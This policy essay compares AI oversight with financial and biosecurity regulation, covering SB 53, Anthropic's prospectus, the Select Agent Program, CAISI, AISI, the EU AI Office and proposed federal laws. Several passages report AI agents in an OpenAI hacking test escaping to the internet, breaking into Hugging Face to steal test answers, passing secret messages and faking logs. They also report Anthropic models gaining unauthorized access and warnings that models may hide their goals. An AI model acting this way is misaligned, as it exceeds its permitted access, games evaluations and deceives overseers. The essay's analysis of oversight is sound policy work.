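SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public accusation came in February, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI disputed this and called the relevant wording in its framework ambiguous. Because developers write their own frameworks under SB 53, one with a vague framework is less likely to be found in violation than one that makes precise promises. Listed companies have less room for this defense because they don't write the accounting rules they follow.

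In July the incident reporting rules failed to cover a serious attack, described in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards off and, it believed, no internet connection. The models were running as agents, which can carry out long tasks unsupervised. They used a previously unknown software flaw to get online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

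A Cal OES official told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone. In late August, after the hearing, two AI research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published an outside investigation which found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

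That sequence supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism, that officials may need a detailed report to work out whether the law requires a report at all. They suggest requiring a report whenever an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure. They also want officials to have the power to investigate, because a report under SB 53 need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use.

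OpenAI voluntarily gave METR and Redwood access and set the terms. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted them to an 18-day period, though it had detected irregular activity weeks earlier. METR and Redwood also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An inspector with legal powers would not have had to accept those limits.

State Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened his own investigation. Voters elect him separately from the governor, who controls Cal OES, so that agency's view of the threshold did not settle the matter. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying. Cal OES must start publishing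 anonymized annual totals in January 2027, but a low total could mean either that little went wrong or that the definition excluded most problems.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (Direct Message News, 2026). The prospectus is the part of the registration statement that investors receive. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus had 69,800 words on risk and Meta's had 15,600. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. One model used a password it found to become an administrator, change settings and view somebody's personal information.

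Anthropic also described dangers inside the company. Nolan (2026) quotes several of these warnings in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Claude models do a growing share of the company's research, including its safety research, and Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also warned that it might become less able to measure alignment as models got better at hiding their objectives. These warnings are public, unlike the confidential summaries of internal risk that developers send to California.

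Mills calls the document unusually candid. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who read it closely, thinks Anthropic played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating misalignment as an ordinary business problem. A long list of warnings also helps the company legally, because investors who lose money will find it harder to argue that they weren't warned. The share price still rose 17% on the first day.

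The larger limitation is that the prospectus was for investors. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business school dean, argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that Anthropic covered what harms might cost the company but left out how its products might harm everyone else. He found one passing mention of people relying too heavily on AI and no mention of workers losing their skills. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for people who do not own shares.

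Investor disclosure can omit harms to outsiders because they are too small or too large. If a model did $10 million of damage to a hospital's computers, the hospital might have to close wards, but the damage would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. Anthropic might not have to tell investors unless the attack threatened its reputation or contracts. At the other extreme, shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a one in a thousand chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $1 billion, so even perfectly informed investors would have a financial reason to care about only a fifth of the danger.

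### Evidence from financial markets

Mandatory disclosure seems to work for investors. In 1964 Congress extended the disclosure rules for companies listed on stock exchanges to large companies whose shares traded elsewhere, requiring them to provide audited accounts and details of insiders' shareholdings. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared these companies with listed companies that already followed the rules. Between the first proposal and the law taking effect, shares in the most affected companies returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than the comparison predicted. These shares gained about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply.

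In a shorter version published in 2006, Greenstone and colleagues concluded that these benefits substantially outweighed the cost of compliance, but they could not tell how much of the gain was new value and how much was transferred from company insiders. An earlier study by the economist George Benston (1973) found no measurable benefit from the original 1934 rules.

The 1964 result transfers poorly to AI safety because it measures gains to shareholders. Greenstone and colleagues think disclosure worked by making managers focus more narrowly on shareholder value. The same pressure could lead an AI developer to release models sooner. A safety disclosure law might work as intended and still lower the developer's share price, for instance by revealing a flaw that delayed a product.

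The best-known failure of inspection, the SEC's other method, is its failure to detect Bernard Madoff's fraud. Madoff claimed to invest his clients' money but paid withdrawals out of new deposits. The SEC's Office of Inspector General (2009) found in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* that the agency had received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations and still missed the fraud, which ended only when Madoff confessed. By then, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist.

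The SEC's examiners were often inexperienced, and they relied on records and explanations from Madoff himself. One team drafted a letter asking an outside body for independent trading data but never sent it, because the data would have taken too long to review. A single such request could have shown that he was not making the trades he claimed. The SEC's inspector general found no evidence that staff had been lenient with Madoff because of improper ties to him.

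So an inspector can have access and independence and still fail for lack of expertise. An AI developer's records could also be wrong even if everyone at the company was honest, because its models might falsify them, as OpenAI's agents did with some of their own logs. Inspectors would need evidence from outside the company, such as from the cloud companies that supply its computers or organizations that its models have attacked.

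### Harm that nobody can repay

Penalties after the event make more sense for fraud than for a catastrophe. The trustee for Madoff's bankrupt firm has recovered more than $14 billion, most of what clients had paid in, but no court could restore the lives lost to an engineered virus. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company less once the damages exceed what it owns, and a $1 million penalty cap is far below that level. Disclosure could still prevent a disaster if someone reads the report in time and has the power to act, but neither SB 53 nor securities law lets a regulator stop a model's release because it is dangerous.

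Supporters of SB 53 reply that governments do not yet know enough to use such a power well. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, calls this an evidence dilemma, because acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. It presents SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later policy. This is a good argument for collecting the right information. A regulator could begin to estimate how often safety tests miss a dangerous model by comparing developers' test results with what their models later did. It would need reports of near misses to do this, but SB 53 mostly asks for reports of harm. The law also requires developers to summarise only the internal risk assessments they carry out, so a company that assesses less has less to report, a problem Arnold and Llerena warn of in such rules.

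US drug regulation began with labelling rules and inspection, before the FDA had the power to review new drugs. Before 1938, federal law punished false labels, so the FDA's legal ground for seizing the poisonous Elixir Sulfanilamide was that the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. The agency already had chemists who could identify the poison and inspectors who could track down the bottles. That experience helped after the deaths led Congress to let it review new drugs.

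## What does biosecurity show about adding a safety division to an existing agency?

In 1995 a man in Ohio bought plague bacteria by mail order. In response, Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services the next year to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins and to control their movement between laboratories. The department gave the job to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, which already employed specialists in these diseases. In the fall of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. Congress then extended the controls to anyone who possessed or used a listed pathogen or toxin, and gave the Department of Agriculture similar powers over diseases of animals and plants.

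One division in the CDC and another in the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service now run these controls together as the Federal Select Agent Program. "Select agents" are the pathogens and toxins on its list. The program is small, with about $26.5 million across both divisions in fiscal 2016, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Yet it can stop any laboratory, including an Army laboratory, from working with a select agent.

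A laboratory needs the Select Agent Program's permission to possess anthrax, even if it never leaves the building. This control applies earlier than the FDA approval a drug company needs to sell a drug. A similar rule for AI would also cover models that developers never release.

### How the program works

The list had 66 entries in March 2017, including the Ebola virus and the poison ricin. The two departments had placed the 13 most open to deliberate misuse in a top tier with stricter security. They must review the list at least every two years. For human diseases, they weigh how much harm an agent does, how easily it spreads and whether treatments exist.

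To register, a laboratory names the agents it wants, the people who will handle them, the rooms they will use and the work they plan. It must appoint an official responsible for compliance and write security and safety plans. Inspectors visit before the Federal Select Agent Program issues a certificate, which lasts up to three years. A new room or a new line of research then requires an amendment. The program's annual report for 2024, the latest, counts 230 registrations at the end of the year, some of which cover several laboratories at one institution. During the year, the program approved 960 amendments and seven new registrations, one of which had been pending since 2019.

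Everyone must pass an FBI electronic records check before getting access to a select agent, and again every three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. That year, the FBI identified 18 others whom the law bars from access, most often because they were in the country illegally.

The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. Inspectors can arrive without warning. They work through checklists, read training and inventory records, examine the rooms and interview staff. One or two people can finish a simple laboratory in a day, while a large complex can take ten people a couple of weeks.

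Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release of a select agent. "Release" includes exposing a worker to an agent as well as letting one escape. In 2024 the program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. None of the releases made anyone ill. Under California's SB 53, AI developers would report few such near misses.

When inspectors find violations, the program can respond in stages. A laboratory with several serious or repeated problems has 30 days to fix them or can agree to a longer corrective plan, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. In an urgent case, the program can suspend work with one agent, by one scientist or in one room while the rest of the laboratory stays open. It can also suspend or revoke the whole registration. To seek a fine, which can reach $500,000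 per violation, it must refer the laboratory to investigators elsewhere in the two departments. It refers suspected crimes to the FBI. In 2024, the program made no suspensions, put one laboratory on a corrective plan, referred one for a possible fine and referred 14 matters to the FBI.

The program reports that work with select agents in registered laboratories has caused no worker deaths and no illness among the general public since 2003. That is a good record, but two decades is too short a period to show much about the risk of a very rare disaster. The accidents of 2014 and 2015 are also cause for concern, despite the absence of casualties.

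### Two accidents with anthrax

The first accident began on June 5, 2014, in the CDC's bioterrorism response laboratory, where a scientist was testing whether a machine could identify anthrax faster than existing methods. The scientist had to kill the bacteria with acid before moving them to laboratories with lighter protection. Anthrax forms spores, which are much harder to kill, but the scientist used a method that colleagues had developed for *Brucella*, a bacterium that does not form them. As a check, the scientist put samples that had spent ten minutes in the acid on growth plates and looked at them a day later, though a colleague had recommended waiting two days. Nothing had grown, so the material went to the other laboratories.

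The laboratory discovered the mistake by luck. The scientist meant to sterilize the plates and throw them away but had trouble opening the sterilizer door, so the plates went back into the incubator for another week. On June 13 a second scientist saw anthrax growing on one of them. In its report, the CDC (2014) acknowledged that nobody would have discovered the mistake if the plates had gone into the sterilizer on time. The agency advised 81 staff to take antibiotics. None became ill, and later experiments suggested that the material sent out, which had spent 24 hours in the acid, contained few or no live spores.

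Thomas Frieden, then the CDC's director, told Congress in his testimony, *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, that the incident happened mainly because no senior scientist had reviewed a written plan for the experiment. The same laboratory had sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006. Frieden had also just learned that another CDC laboratory had contaminated a mild flu sample with the deadly H5N1 strain and shipped it to the Agriculture Department. The department's scientists had told that laboratory about the problem in May. The CDC attributed the late report partly to staff who did not understand the reporting rules for select agents, which another part of the CDC enforces.

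The second accident went on for about 12 years. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, used radiation to kill anthrax spores and shipped them to laboratories that were developing defenses against biological weapons. It tested each batch and issued a "death certificate" for it. On May 22, 2015, a private company told the CDC that some of the supposedly dead spores it had received were alive. Dugway retested the 33 batches it still had, and 17 contained live spores. Samples from those batches had reached 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). At a hearing in July 2015, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016), Representative Diana DeGette said that 86 laboratories had received live spores from Dugway and passed them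 on to 106 more.

Inspectors had visited Dugway every two or three years without finding the problem. Army investigators reported that laboratories prepared extensively for announced inspections and cut back their work during them. The inspectors read the procedures and checked the building but did not review how Dugway made its product. Some staff had also falsified or carelessly filled in the records behind the death certificates.

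An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. It might confirm that a developer had run its safety tests and filed the results without asking whether those tests would detect a dangerous model. The science at Dugway was also weak. The rules exempted dead anthrax only if it contained no live spores, but proving that required using up the whole batch in testing. The investigators recommended defining an acceptable level of uncertainty, which an AI safety standard would also need.

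The program did show that it could discipline another department. In August the Army's investigators found contamination outside the protective equipment in one of Dugway's laboratories. The CDC reinspected the site and, within four days, suspended its registration for every select agent. Since then the program has required laboratories to validate their methods for killing pathogens, and in February 2017 it decided to make routine inspections between renewals unannounced. However, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), an earlier review, found that nobody knew how many times laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely between 2003 and 2015.

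### An agency inspecting itself

GAO's 2017 review assessed the program's independence, ability to carry out inspections, expertise, transparency and enforcement, and found shortcomings in all five. Independence was the hardest to fix because the CDC and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service both own laboratories that the program regulates.

The agencies had tried to separate the two roles. In 2003 the CDC moved its division to an office that had no registered laboratories. In 2012 the two agencies agreed that the Agriculture Department's inspectors would lead inspections of CDC laboratories, and in March 2015 they added that the CDC would lead inspections of Agriculture Department laboratories. Later that year, the Agriculture Department's division still led at least three inspections of the department's own laboratories, including one at a laboratory belonging to the division's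 parent agency. Officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change. CDC inspectors also still took part in inspections of CDC laboratories, because they knew more about human diseases than the Agriculture Department's inspectors did.

Enforcement also looked uneven. Between 2003 and 2016 the program suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one at a federal laboratory, and no federal laboratory had ever paid a fine. The health department's inspector general argued that fines would only move money within the government and that corrective plans worked better. That is a reasonable argument about fines, but it does not explain why the program did not refer the health department's own laboratories to the inspector general after two incidents in 2014 in which they failed to kill pathogens, when it referred various other laboratories for the same failure.

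A division that regulates AI companies would rarely have to inspect its own agency's models, but the agency might want the industry to grow, which would create a similar conflict. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress responded to criticism by moving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and would house the MONITOR Act's licensing office, is also responsible for promoting American business.

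Britain avoids much of this conflict. Its Health and Safety Executive, an independent workplace safety agency, inspects laboratories and owns none of those it oversees. It began inspecting them after a smallpox outbreak in 1978, and it took over oversight of work on animal diseases after a laboratory released foot-and-mouth virus in 2007. It cannot fine or prosecute other government bodies, though. Canada's regulator sits in the same department as some of the laboratories it licenses, much as in the United States. GAO also spoke to officials from France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, which had permanently handed inspection of one laboratory to another jurisdiction because of a conflict of interest. GAO described how these countries' systems worked but did not measure whether their laboratories had fewer accidents, so the comparison suggests that British independence is a sensible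 design but does not prove that it prevents leaks.

### Help and competition from the host

The program's managers and many laboratories preferred to keep it in its host agencies. An inspector who came across unfamiliar equipment could ask a CDC scientist about it. The host agencies also supplied administrative services and extra money when the program needed them, and the CDC's division was part of an emergency response office that could react quickly to incidents such as Dugway. A new agency would have to develop or pay for all of this itself.

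However, the program's main legal powers came from Congress, not from its host. The CDC is chiefly a scientific and public health agency, and the program can close laboratories because laws Congress passed in 1996 and 2002 allow it to. Congress has given CAISI no such power over AI models.

The inspection divisions also had to compete with their agencies' other work. Inspectors applied for training money from the same budget as the agencies' scientists, and the agencies gave priority to people presenting research at conferences, which inspectors seldom did. The Agriculture Department's inspectors typically spent 50% to 75% of their time traveling. With only 11 inspector positions in 2017 (the CDC had 51), their division had assigned a security specialist to review ventilation systems, which keep pathogens from escaping. One laboratory told GAO that it lost a grant because the program took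 more than a year to approve an amendment.

The program's history also affected its priorities. Congress had created it to stop terrorists, so inspectors spent much of their time counting vials and checking records, even confirming that a "Rob" in one document was the "Robert" in another. Experts told GAO that the counting did little to prevent theft, since a thief could take a tiny sample, grow more and leave the vial in place. A thief can similarly copy an AI model's weights and leave the original in place. Laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003, and the recent accidents came from unsafe procedures. Officials at the Agriculture Department's division replied that their mandate was security and that a lock on a door was much easier to check than whether people worked safely. British and Canadian inspectors spent less time on inventories and concentrated on the laboratories with the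 greatest risks.

GAO made 11 recommendations, most of them in pairs addressed to the two agencies. GAO now lists all 11 as implemented.

| Problem in 2017 | What the program did by 2020 |
|---|---|
| Agencies sometimes led inspections of their own laboratories | Wrote a joint procedure under which each agency's division leads inspections of the other agency's laboratories, and checked assignments before and after each visit |
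| No formal assessment of conflicts of interest | Commissioned an outside review, which made eight recommendations in 2019, and planned regular reviews by an independent board |
| Inspections did not focus on the greatest risks | Scored laboratories on their size, agents and past violations, and scheduled inspections accordingly |
| Laboratories learned little from one another's mistakes | Agreed to share common violations, equipment failures and good practices |
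| Gaps in staffing and training | Assessed both divisions' needs and created joint courses for new and experienced inspectors |

These improvements show that GAO, Congress's auditor, can get a small division to change. But GAO had asked the program to identify the riskiest activities, and the new scores rank laboratories instead. A well-run laboratory using a bad method to kill spores might still score well. Both divisions are also still part of agencies that own regulated laboratories.

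The program has become faster at issuing inspection reports. In 2016 the CDC's division met its target of 30 business days for about 73% of its reports. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program as a whole met the target for 88% of its 164 final reports, even though funding for both host departments lapsed that fall (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

### Dangers that are not on the list

With a list, laboratories know exactly what they need permission for, but the program has no authority over a pathogen that is not on it. GAO gave the example of West Nile virus, which some laboratories handle under high containment although it is not a select agent.

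New diseases make this problem worse. When SARS, a severe respiratory illness, reached Canada in 2003, officials could not find out which laboratories held the virus, because no law required laboratories to tell them. Canada now regulates any pathogen whose characteristics call for a certain level of protection, which covers thousands of pathogens. The United States did not add the SARS virus to its list until 2012. At the end of 2024, the list still covered the virus that causes COVID-19 only if scientists had deliberately added genes that make the SARS virus harmful. A scientist who found another way to make the COVID-19 virus more dangerous might not need the program's permission.

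Regulators update the rules, but slowly. A January 2024 proposal in the Federal Register (2024) included a requirement to report discoveries of select agents, almost ten years after workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storage room. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (2024) amended and republished its part of the select agent list in December 2024.

A list would work even less well for frontier AI, because every new model is in effect a new agent. A fixed threshold, such as the computing power used in training, avoids naming models one by one but misses a smaller model that learns the same dangerous skill as a larger one. Under Canada's approach, the rule would depend on what a model can do. The regulator would then have to test a model before knowing whether the rule applied to it, so it would need access even to models that turned out to be harmless. Broad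 coverage also leaves inspectors less time for each site. Canada licenses its lower-risk laboratories for five years at a time and might not visit them during that period.

### Calls for a separate agency

In 2009 GAO recommended that the government choose a single body to decide how many high-containment laboratories the country needed, what combined risk they posed and how to oversee them. At the 2015 hearing on Dugway, the subcommittee's chairman, Tim Murphy, promised to explore "the possibility of an independent agency". DeGette pointed out that the subcommittee had already held hearings on laboratory safety in 2007, 2009 and 2014. The two divisions remained in their existing agencies.

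Two proposals have since revived the idea. In 2024 David Gillum, Rebecca Moritz and Gregory Koblentz, specialists in biosafety and biodefense, proposed a national biosafety and biosecurity agency to combine responsibilities now scattered across the government. Senator Rand Paul's narrower Risky Research Review Act, introduced that year and again in 2025, would create an independent nine-member board with the power to block federal funding for high-risk research on pathogens. The agencies that fund such research now also judge its risks, a conflict of interest much like the one GAO found in the Select Agent Program.

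A separate agency would end self-inspection and could give laboratories a single set of rules, but it would lack easy access to the CDC's scientists. Britain's regulator partly solves that problem by consulting committees of outside experts on scientific questions. It expects its own inspectors to know the rules and the principles of safe laboratory work. An independent AI regulator could do the same, although many of the outside experts would have worked for the companies it regulates or hope to.

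The White House has meanwhile changed policy on risky pathogen research without creating an agency. On May 5, 2025, Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or contagious in specified ways. He gave his science office 120 days to replace a Biden administration policy on such research that was due to take effect on May 6. In July, *Science* reported that the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, had suspended dozens of pathogen studies. The deadline passed in September without a replacement policy. As with the AI models held back in the summer of 2026, the government stopped the work before finishing the rules for deciding what could go ahead.

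Because the pause works through funding, it does not apply to a private laboratory that pays for its own experiments. If the pathogen is not a select agent, such a laboratory may need no federal permission. Trump's order also called for a strategy to cover privately funded research, including proposals for new laws if existing powers were not enough.

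## How have governments added AI oversight to bodies they already had?

Unlike the Select Agent Program, the units that test AI models for the US and British governments have no legal powers of their own. Both governments set up these units quickly inside existing departments, and developers give them access by agreement. The European Union and New York State instead wrote laws and each assigned an existing body to carry them out.

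### Testing by agreement in Washington and London

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that publishes measurement and technical standards but does not regulate. The Biden administration started the center in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Trump's Commerce Department kept it, renamed it in June 2025, and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness.

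For fiscal 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on its AI Safety Institute. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for what a very good AI engineer earns. At that rate, the whole budget would have paid for ten engineers, with nothing left for computers.

The center gets access to models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and three more companies followed in May 2026. In September 2025 the center published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. This result is more credible from a government tester than from an American developer, whose motives readers would have suspected. That is one reason the White House's reported order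 in June 2026 to pause public reports mattered.

CAISI cannot stop a release, so a bad test result matters only if someone else acts on it. A May blog post, *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026), argued that the center was becoming a checkpoint in practice anyway, because serious developers could no longer ignore it. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner welcomed the arrangement as an "early alert system" that protects the public without a licensing regime. Such a system still depends on officials responding sensibly to the alerts. In the case of Fable 5, the Commerce Department went straight to export controls, and CAISI's tests later helped reverse the decision.

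Members of Congress have tried to establish the center in law. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a provision that would require the department to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days. A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but the center would still need separate powers to demand a model or block one.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in 2023 as a task force on frontier AI, to which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave £100 million. The task force became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its current name in February 2025. The institute has had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and pays well above the usual civil service scale.

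The British institute's funding did not guarantee it access to companies' models. Sunak announced in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early access to their models. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test anything before release. Access improved later in 2024, when the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch.

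By December 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models and found a way past the safeguards of every one, but the work was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological questions in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Giving developers such results so they can fix their safeguards before launch may be the most useful thing a tester without legal powers can do.

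The department that houses the institute also promotes the British technology industry. When the government renamed the institute, it also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute has still published awkward findings about Anthropic's models, including this month's report on how often Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation. So a tester can publish candid findings about a company its own department wants to work with, at least while ministers allow it. Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the institute still relies on companies' voluntary agreement.

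### The EU AI Office

In 2024, the European Commission set up its AI Office inside the directorate that handles digital policy and made it responsible for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Those rules have applied since August 2, 2025. They are strictest for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

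For the first year, the office could advise companies on these duties but could not penalize them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the duties, using powers that formally belong to the Commission.

The office normally begins by demanding documents. If these don't show whether a developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The developer must give access to the model through its ordinary interface or by more intrusive means, including access to the source code. The Commission can then tell the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These instructions are called "requests" in the Act, but a developer that ignores one, or refuses access to the model, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15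 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53.

These powers are far greater than those of CAISI or the British institute, but they have three large gaps. The Act does not require approval before release, so a developer can launch a model while the office is still asking questions. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. And the rules barely cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research, since they apply to models placed on the European market.

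The Commission may also be slow. The same directorate enforces the EU's law on large online platforms. It opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. A frontier model might be released and replaced in that time. Companies may comply early to avoid a case, as they often do with the Commission, but a developer in a hurry could decide to risk the fine.

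Staffing also limits the AI Office. It has had more than 125 staff, far more than CAISI, but many of them work on research funding, industry's use of AI or other parts of the Act. In 2025 the office invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control.

The European Commission, which houses the AI Office, also wants Europe to build more AI and negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Less than two weeks later, the Commission fined Google almost €3 billion under competition law. Foreign pressure therefore does not always work, though ordering a leading American model off the market would be a harder test of the Commission's willingness to resist it.

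### New York's financial regulator

New York's RAISE Act creates an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The choice is unusual because the department already inspects companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Large frontier developers will have to register with the office, pay towards its costs, publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The office can write rules and will publish an annual report, but it cannot stop a release. The state attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

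The department knows little about frontier models, but banks and insurers in New York already pay for their own supervision and must report cyberattacks to it within 72 hours. The office therefore starts with established routines for collecting fees and handling sensitive reports, which CAISI has never needed. It will still have to find people who can judge whether an AI developer's incident report makes sense.

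An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed that rule. The change fits a pattern that the Center for Strategic and International Studies describes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what the industry already did became law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly describes the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

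### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. As introduced, the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, receive incident reports and license private evaluators, called independent verification organizations. The main rules would be due within 180 days.

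Larger companies would have more duties. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose critical incidents within 72 hours. A developer would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would have to hire a licensed evaluator for continuous assessment and a report at least every six months. The evaluator would examine models in internal use as well as released ones, which would close much of the gap left by approval at release.

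The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If a small company found a cheap way to train a dangerous model, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California does. This test gives the evaluator very little guidance. The evaluator would have to weigh faster drug research and cheaper software against a small chance of an epidemic, and one competent evaluator could put that chance at one in a thousand while another put it at one in a million.

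Only the Commerce Secretary could stop a model, by issuing an emergency order against an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover development and internal use as well as release. The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which could rest on a preliminary judgment before the technical assessment was complete. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.

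Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1. The developer would have until March 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request, by April 10 at the latest. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days, on April 15. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before then, with written reasons. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly by making a new finding each time. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

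Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The government could therefore have imposed and lifted the summer's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI before any judge considered whether the evidence was good enough. The developers would still have been better off than they were in June, because the government would have had to state its reasons, show them its evidence at a hearing and notify Congress within three days.

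The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This seems designed to prevent another improvised shutdown, but it might not, because the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow and an administration could justify an export control by citing a lesser danger to national security.

The new regulator's own standing would be weak. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary and would have to consult this official before stopping a model, but could go ahead without the official's agreement. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, noted that the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce. It explains the exception as a holdover from an earlier draft, which gave the job to a CAISI director appointed by the Secretary.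 The July bill never mentions CAISI, so it is unclear what would happen to the people in the department who already test models.

Critics focused on how the bill would stop states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. The sponsors' summary listed the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would displace, according to the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. New York's office could have lost most of its work soon after opening. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, added that the bill gave whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. Members of the public could report a safety incident in confidence, but an employee who did so would have had no new protection from dismissal.

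### The November proposals

Trahan revised the bill in November to address several of these complaints. Under the new version, the Senate would confirm the regulator's head, the government would assign evaluators to developers, and stronger state laws would remain in force. The regulator could also order a developer to correct a problem. In the July version, the evaluator recommended corrections, and later regulations would determine when a developer had to make them. A regulator that can order corrections can require better safeguards long before a catastrophe is imminent, as the Select Agent Program can.

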